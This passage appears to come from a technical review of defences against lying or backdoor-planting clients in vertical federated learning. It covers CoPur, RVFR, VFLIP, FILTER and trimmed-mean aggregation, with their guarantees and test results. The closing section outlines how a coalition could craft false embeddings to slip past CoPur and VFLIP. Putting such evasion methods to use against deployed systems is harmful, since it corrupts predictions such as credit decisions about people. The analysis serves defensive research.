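### Finding the nearest consistent embeddings

CoPur is designed to repair false embeddings at prediction time. It uses an autoencoder, a network with an encoder $E$ that compresses a vector into fewer numbers and a decoder $D$ that rebuilds the vector from them. The server trains the autoencoder on everyone's honest embeddings, joined end to end, so that it learns which combinations normally occur. The trained autoencoder returns those combinations almost unchanged and distorts others.

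When the server receives a vector $z$, which may contain false blocks, it looks for a consistent vector $u$ that differs from $z$ in as few blocks as possible:

$$\min_{u}\;\sum_{k}\mathbf{1}\{z_k\neq u_k\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(E(u))=u$$

This search is too slow to run exactly, so CoPur minimises the total distance between the blocks instead:

$$\min_{u}\;\sum_{k}\|z_k-u_k\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(E(u))=u$$

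The distances are not squared, so that one false value cannot pull the result arbitrarily far. Suppose four clients would all honestly send the same number, and the server receives 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and −5. The consistent vectors are those with four equal entries. Minimising the sum of squared distances gives the average, −0.8, which the malicious client can make as low as it likes. Minimising the sum of unsquared distances gives 0.6, because moving from 0.6 towards −5 reduces one distance but increases each of the other three by the same amount.

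If client 4's number is unrelated to the other clients' numbers, then 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and −5 is a consistent vector, so CoPur does not change it.

#### When the repair succeeds

Let $v$ be the difference between any two vectors that the decoder can produce. Liu, Xie and colleagues prove that CoPur recovers the honest embeddings exactly if, for every set $C$ of $f$ clients,

$$\sum_{k\notin C}\|v_k\|>\sum_{k\in C}\|v_k\|$$

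The lying clients' blocks must account for less than half of the difference between the honest vector and any other consistent vector. Moving from the honest vector to another consistent one reduces the distance to the false blocks by at most the right-hand side, and increases the distance to the honest blocks by the left-hand side, which is larger. The honest vector therefore has the smallest total distance.

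This condition is stricter than the $2f+1$ limit because it also applies to pairs with the same label and depends on the size of each difference. For Cara and Dan, clients 1 and 2 each account for exactly half of the difference, so CoPur gives the two applicants the same score.

A client that sends nothing is easier to handle than one that sends a false embedding, because the server knows which block is missing. The server only needs any two different consistent vectors to differ in at least one of the blocks it received.

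Real autoencoders reproduce honest embeddings only approximately. For such autoencoders, the theorem bounds the error in the repaired embeddings, provided the condition holds for all pairs further apart than this bound. Liu, Xie and colleagues suggest smoothing the server model so that errors of this size can't change its prediction, but their reported results use a model without smoothing.

The CoPur paper calls its defence certifiably robust, but a certificate would be hard to get in practice because it depends on a condition that nobody can easily check for a trained autoencoder. According to the supplement, the number of malicious clients the defence can tolerate can be calculated only in extreme cases, such as when all clients send the same embedding.

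The experimental settings give reason to doubt that this condition holds. In one test, four clients sent 60 numbers each, and the autoencoder's narrow layer had 150 numbers. Fixing two clients' blocks constrains at most 120 of those 150 dimensions, so the autoencoder can generally still produce vectors that differ only in the other two blocks. Such pairs break the condition even for one malicious client. The exact guarantee could still hold if the trained autoencoder used no more than 120 dimensions, and the approximate one could hold if all such pairs were close together.

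#### The tests

Liu, Xie and colleagues tested CoPur on two datasets. They divided NUS-WIDE, a set of images with text tags, among four clients. They divided ExtraSensory, a set of phone and smartwatch readings, among ten clients to predict whether the user was sitting.

In the targeted attack, the lying client used white-box knowledge of the server model and the honest clients' embeddings, and the size of its false embedding was not limited. The table shows accuracy under attack, with the middle column for a server that runs the received vector through the autoencoder once, without searching for the nearest consistent vector.

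| | No defence | Autoencoder only | CoPur |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE, 1 of 4 lies | 4.5% | 81.3% | 83.7% |
| NUS-WIDE, 1 lies and 1 is silent | 4.2% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| ExtraSensory, 1 of 10 lies | 40.4% | 53.6% | 79.0% |
| ExtraSensory, 1 lies and 2 are silent | 36.0% | 75.2% | 81.1% |

CoPur made a large difference on ExtraSensory, where its accuracy without an attack was 85.7%. On NUS-WIDE, the autoencoder alone did nearly as well as CoPur. The attacker calculated its false embedding as if the server used no defence, so the autoencoder may have protected the model mainly because the attack did not account for it.

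A second attack needs no knowledge at all. Each malicious client reverses the sign of its honest embedding and multiplies it by a number such as 10. On ExtraSensory, CoPur remained accurate when three of the ten clients did this. Its accuracy dropped noticeably with four, although it still beat the alternatives.

These tests are also easier for the defence than a typical VFL project would be, because the same organisation owns all the sensors and protects them during training, so the autoencoder learns from genuine embeddings. Liu, Xie and colleagues say that a malicious client in VFL would probably attack during training as well.

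### Repairing the training data

An earlier defence by an overlapping team covers training too. Liu, Xie and colleagues, in *RVFR* (2021), assume that only a few clients are malicious and that those clients poison only a few people's embeddings. Training has four stages:

1. The server trains each client's local model separately, with a temporary server model, so a malicious client can't influence the others. It records the final embeddings.
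2. It trains an autoencoder on the recorded embeddings, in a way that ignores a few badly corrupted people.
3. It repairs each person's embeddings by finding a nearby consistent vector, much as CoPur does.
4. It trains the real server model on the repaired embeddings.

If $H^j$ is the recorded vector for person $j$ and $L^j$ is the estimate of the honest one, the second stage minimises

$$\|E(L)\|_{2,1}+\lambda\sum_j\|H^j-L^j\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad L=D(E(L))$$

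The first term encourages the autoencoder to use few dimensions. The second lets a few people's vectors be far from their estimates, so the autoencoder doesn't have to learn the poisoned vectors.

For a linear autoencoder, the paper proves that this stage finds the honest patterns exactly if the poisoned share of people, $\beta$, is small enough:

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\le\frac{9}{121\,\mu r}$$

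Here $r$ is the number of dimensions in the honest data, and $\mu$ is at least 1 and rises if a few people dominate some dimension. With ten dimensions, the guarantee holds only if the attacker poisons at most 0.74% of people, even when $\mu = 1$. The coalition in Lee and colleagues' backdoor attack poisoned up to 1%, so it could exceed that limit.

The experiment used NUS-WIDE with one malicious client, whose trigger was a particular text tag. With four clients, RVFR reduced the backdoor's success rate from 49.3% to 3.6%, while accuracy on clean data fell from 86.4% to 83.5%. With two clients, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 9.5%, and accuracy hardly changed.

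The repair theorem requires more than half of the blocks to be honest, so it can't explain the two-client result. That result may be mostly due to ignoring outliers or training the clients separately. Relying on it against a different attack would be risky, because a server with only two clients can't use a majority to identify which one is lying.

With separate training, a client in a relaxed protocol also wouldn't need to see the other clients' embeddings during the first stage. It could still take several local steps with a copy of its temporary server model. The likely drawback is that clients couldn't adjust their local models to complement one another.

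### Letting clients' embeddings vote

*VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) exploits a weakness of backdoors in VFL. During training, the attacker adds its trigger to the data of people with the target label, but at prediction time it adds the trigger to other people's data. The trigger then appears beside honest clients' embeddings that it rarely or never accompanied in training.

VFLIP trains a masked autoencoder to reconstruct one client's embedding from those of other clients. Half of the training tasks use the embeddings of all the other clients, and half use only one other client's embedding. The training data are the embeddings from the last pass of VFL training, including the poisoned ones.

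For each new person, the server uses client $j$'s embedding to predict client $i$'s. If $\hat h_{j\to i}$ is the prediction, the suspicion score is

$$s_{j\to i}=\|\hat h_{j\to i}-h_i\|$$

Client $i$ gets a vote against it if the score is above a threshold $t_i$, which is the client's average score in training plus 2 or 2.5 standard deviations. The server removes every embedding with votes from more than half of all clients. It then uses the autoencoder to reconstruct all the embeddings from the remaining ones, which can weaken small triggers that escaped the vote.

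This procedure can tolerate a coalition only if it is a minority, and Cho and colleagues tested it close to that limit. With eight clients, the server needs five votes to remove an embedding. Three attackers with matching triggers would probably not produce votes against one another, so the five votes would have to come from the embeddings of all five honest clients.

In that test, the attackers knew the labels, shared their information and acted together. They used VILLAIN and the attack from *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks*, which places its trigger in the raw data. The backdoors' success rates were:

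| | Data trigger, no defence | Data trigger, VFLIP | VILLAIN, no defence | VILLAIN, VFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 8.1% | 100% | 5.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 99.9% | 5.4% | 100% | 2.2% |
| Imagenette | 98.5% | 3.0% | 99.8% | 3.1% |
| NUS-WIDE | 99.8% | 14.1% | 100% | 7.9% |
| Bank marketing | 100% | 17.7% | 100% | 17.1% |

Accuracy on clean data fell by about three to four percentage points on average for each dataset. VFLIP performed worst on the bank marketing records, which most resemble a credit agency's data.

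Results were similar with one attacker among four clients. Across all the tests, the average success rate fell from 84.4% to 7.6%. Four other defences, which prune the server model, add noise to the embeddings or train with DP, left most of the backdoors working.

Cho and colleagues also tested an attacker that knows how VFLIP works. In the last pass of training, it adds the trigger to some people who don't have the target label, so the autoencoder learns that the trigger can accompany other embeddings. As the attacker did this more often, the backdoor became slightly more successful against VFLIP but much weaker on a server without VFLIP, because the extra samples taught the server model that the trigger didn't always mean the target label.

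This test is useful but covers only one way to evade the defence. The attacker didn't design the trigger itself to keep suspicion scores low, and the experiments don't cover a one-off false embedding that an attacker calculates after training.

### Training a second server model

*FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) removes the backdoor from the server model instead of repairing embeddings at prediction time. The defence begins only after 85 of 100 passes through the data, because an attacker could start poisoning at any time. The server deliberately lets the first model learn the backdoor, then uses that model to find the poisoned samples.

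One filter detects embeddings that are too alike. If a client sends almost identical embeddings for many people with the same label, as HASSLE's attacker does, the server gives those people random labels. This removes the link between the repeated embedding and the target label.

The second filter looks for subtler triggers by training a new server model from scratch:

1. It starts with the 15% of samples on which the old model has the highest loss. Poisoned samples usually have a low loss there, because the trigger makes them easy to classify.
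2. It gradually adds more samples, up to 90%, choosing those with the highest value of
$$\text{score}=\frac{\ell_{\text{old}}}{|\ell_{\text{old}}-\ell_{\text{new}}|}$$
3. In the last two passes, it also trains on the lowest-scoring 10% with shuffled labels, to break any remaining link between the trigger and the target.

For example, a poisoned sample might have a loss of 0.01 on the old model and 2.00 on the new one, which gives a score of about 0.005. An honest sample with losses of 0.10 and 0.15 would score 2. After training, the server makes its predictions with the new model.

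Hu and colleagues assume one malicious client that knows enough labels to poison the right samples. With two clients on CIFAR-10, FILTER reduced the VILLAIN attack's success rate from 91.0% to 10.5%, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. Clean accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.7%. The success rate of an attack that replaces whole embeddings with a trigger fell from 94.0% to 0.2%.

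The defence was less effective against Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL. On CIFAR-10, it cut the attack's success rate from 73.1% to 23.3%, although another table in the paper gives 28.5% for the defended model. On MNIST, it cut the rate only from 45.9% to 27.3%. The paper says its combined score for accuracy and protection is always at least 0.8, but its table gives 0.687 for this test.

FILTER's first step depends on poisoned samples having an unusually low loss. Hu and colleagues suggest that FILTER can struggle because this may not be true if the backdoor is weak or the ordinary task is very easy.

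FILTER also worked in tests with four and eight clients, still with only one attacker, where most attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. An attacker could try to avoid the defence by starting at pass 90 or stopping at pass 97, but both made the backdoor less successful than the default timing did.

Cleaning the server model does not protect against an attacker who never planted a backdoor. The triggerless attack by Liu, Lou and colleagues follows the protocol throughout training, so FILTER would have no poisoned samples to find.

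### When every client sees the whole input

The defences described so far have to compare embeddings that mean different things. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies an easier setting, in which each client sees the whole input, runs its own complete classifier and sends the server a list of class probabilities. The server combines these lists into one answer, and up to $f$ of the $n$ clients can send false lists.

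The trimmed mean is a simple defence. For each class, the server discards the $f$ highest and the $f$ lowest probabilities and averages the rest. Suppose four honest clients give a borrower a 30%, 40%, 40% and 45% chance of default, and a malicious client reports 100%. The ordinary average is 51%, which predicts default. With $f = 1$, the server discards the 30% and the 100%, and the average falls to about 42%, which predicts no default.

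Trimming can still fail on close calls, because a small change in the average may be enough to alter the top class. Dhasade and colleagues prove that the prediction stays the same as the honest average's if the gap between its two most likely classes is at least

$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa n}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}\right)\sigma,\qquad \kappa=\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the honest clients' probabilities for the class they disagree on most. With 17 clients and 4 liars, the gap must be about $5.6\sigma$. If the two leading classes have average probabilities of 70% and 20%, the clients' estimates can have a standard deviation of no more than about nine percentage points. The guarantee therefore covers mainly inputs on which honest clients already agree.

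#### Training the aggregator against liars

The main proposal in the paper is a trained model that combines the lists, called DeepSet. It runs each client's list through the same small network, averages the results, and runs the average through a second network:

$$\phi(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\mu\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho(z_i)\right)$$

An average doesn't depend on the order of the clients, so the model doesn't have to learn each arrangement of the same lists separately. For 4 liars among 17 clients, this reduces the number of cases from 57,120 to 2,380.

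Dhasade and colleagues then use adversarial training, or training on attacked examples. In each step, the server picks a few clients at random and uses gradients to find false lists that raise the loss. It repeats this for several groups of clients, then updates the model to classify the worst case correctly. At prediction time, the server replaces the average inside the model with a trimmed mean.

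They tested 17 clients, 4 of them corrupted, against six attacks. AG-News is a set of news articles in four categories. The table gives each method's accuracy under the attack that hurt it most:

| | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median | DeepSet with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 49.6% |
| AG-News | 54.9% | 55.3% | 53.2% | 77.5% |

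DeepSet is clearly better than the simple rules, but it still gets about half of the images wrong in the worst case. The proportion of malicious clients also matters. In a test on CIFAR-100 with more uneven data, DeepSet's worst-case accuracy was 33.2% when 3 of 10 clients were malicious and 50.7% when 5 of 25 were.

Two of the six attacks are versions of a new one, the Strongest Inverted Attack, with and without access to the server's model. It pushes the server's prediction towards the second most likely class, which usually requires the smallest perturbation. The version with access reduced DeepSet's accuracy to 51.4% on CIFAR-10, 63.7% on CIFAR-100 and 80.1% on AG-News. An ordinary gradient-based attack did more harm than the Strongest Inverted Attack on both image datasets.

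#### The criticism of CoPur

Dhasade and colleagues also ran CoPur in their setting and report that its performance depends heavily on how large its input values are, because it works with raw scores rather than probabilities. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell nearly to the level of random guessing when malicious clients reversed their scores and multiplied them by 16, or when the number of malicious clients rose from one to four. It also did badly against the Strongest Inverted Attack on CIFAR-10 and AG-News, but did better on CIFAR-100.

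CoPur's theorems cover false embeddings of any size, and its tests on ExtraSensory included multipliers of up to 20. Its failure here suggests that the trained autoencoder didn't satisfy the recovery condition or that the search stopped before it found the best vector. Either would be a practical problem for an agency that relied on the theorems' guarantee.

#### Why the results don't transfer directly

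DeepSet's accuracies are weak evidence of how well a VFL system would resist an attack. When 17 clients classify the same complete photograph, most of them will usually produce different lists for a cat and a dog, so a clear honest majority can remain even if four clients lie. But in VFL, the hospital and the retailer hold different facts about a borrower, so a change in one fact may affect only one block.

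Trimmed means and order-independent models don't suit VFL's embeddings. A trimmed mean would discard a bank's embedding for being higher than a retailer's, although the two measure different things. An order-independent model would not preserve which organisation each embedding came from.

Adversarial training doesn't have this problem, since a server could train on false embeddings in fixed positions. Liu, Xie and colleagues tried adversarial training as an alternative to CoPur, attacking one random block in each training example. Against the targeted attack, the resulting model was 7.3% accurate on NUS-WIDE and 0.0% on ExtraSensory. Redundancy may explain the different results, but probabilities also lie between 0 and 1, while the false embeddings had no size limit.

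### Coalitions that know the defence

A coalition in a relaxed protocol can be expected to know the server model, and it may learn which defence the server uses. The published tests rarely combine the two:

| Defence | Most attackers tested | Did they use the server model? | Did they plan for the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVFR | 1 of 4 | No | No |
| CoPur | 4 of 10 | Only in tests with a single liar | No |
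| VFLIP | 3 of 8 | No | Yes, in a separate test |
| FILTER | 1 of 8 | No | Only by changing when they attacked |
| DeepSet with trimming | 5 of 25 | Yes, in four of the six attacks | Yes, since the model they attacked is part of the defence |

Only DeepSet faced a coalition with both kinds of knowledge, and its clients all saw the whole input.

CoPur's recovery condition indicates how such a coalition could attack it. Instead of sending an extreme embedding, the coalition $C$ looks for another consistent vector $u$ that has the label it wants and is close to the honest clients' embeddings. It then sends its own part of $u$. If $h$ is the honest vector, CoPur will prefer $u$ to $h$ when

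$$\sum_{k\notin C}\|h_k-u_k\|<\sum_{k\in C}\|h_k-u_k\|$$

Suppose clients 1 and 2 want the agency to reject Cara, whose honest embeddings are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. They remember a past defaulter whose embeddings were −0.3, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.4. If they send −0.3 and −0.7 for Cara, the received vector is 0.3 away from the defaulter's and 2.4 away from Cara's, so CoPur would change the two honest embeddings to match the defaulter's. Neither client could do this alone using the same borrower. The received vector would be 1.1 away from Cara's and 1.6 away from the defaulter's if only client 1 lied, and 1.3 and 1.4 away if only client 2 did.

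In Compressed-VFL, the coalition could search its record of past borrowers' embeddings for suitable candidates and train its own autoencoder on them. It still wouldn't know the honest clients' embeddings for Cara, so it would have to guess which past borrower resembled her in those blocks. If it guessed wrong, the repair could succeed.

The same record would help a coalition attack VFLIP. The coalition could train its own masked autoencoder and look for false embeddings that keep the suspicion scores below the thresholds. With three attackers among eight clients, each attacker would need to pass only one honest client's check, provided the attackers' embeddings fit one another. The final reconstruction might still weaken the attack, so the coalition would have to account for that step too.

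With FILTER, a server could keep sending clients the old model for training and never reveal the new one, which would make white-box knowledge less exact. But every client in Compressed-VFL has the labels and compressed embeddings that the server uses to train the new model, so a client that knew the procedure could train a close substitute.
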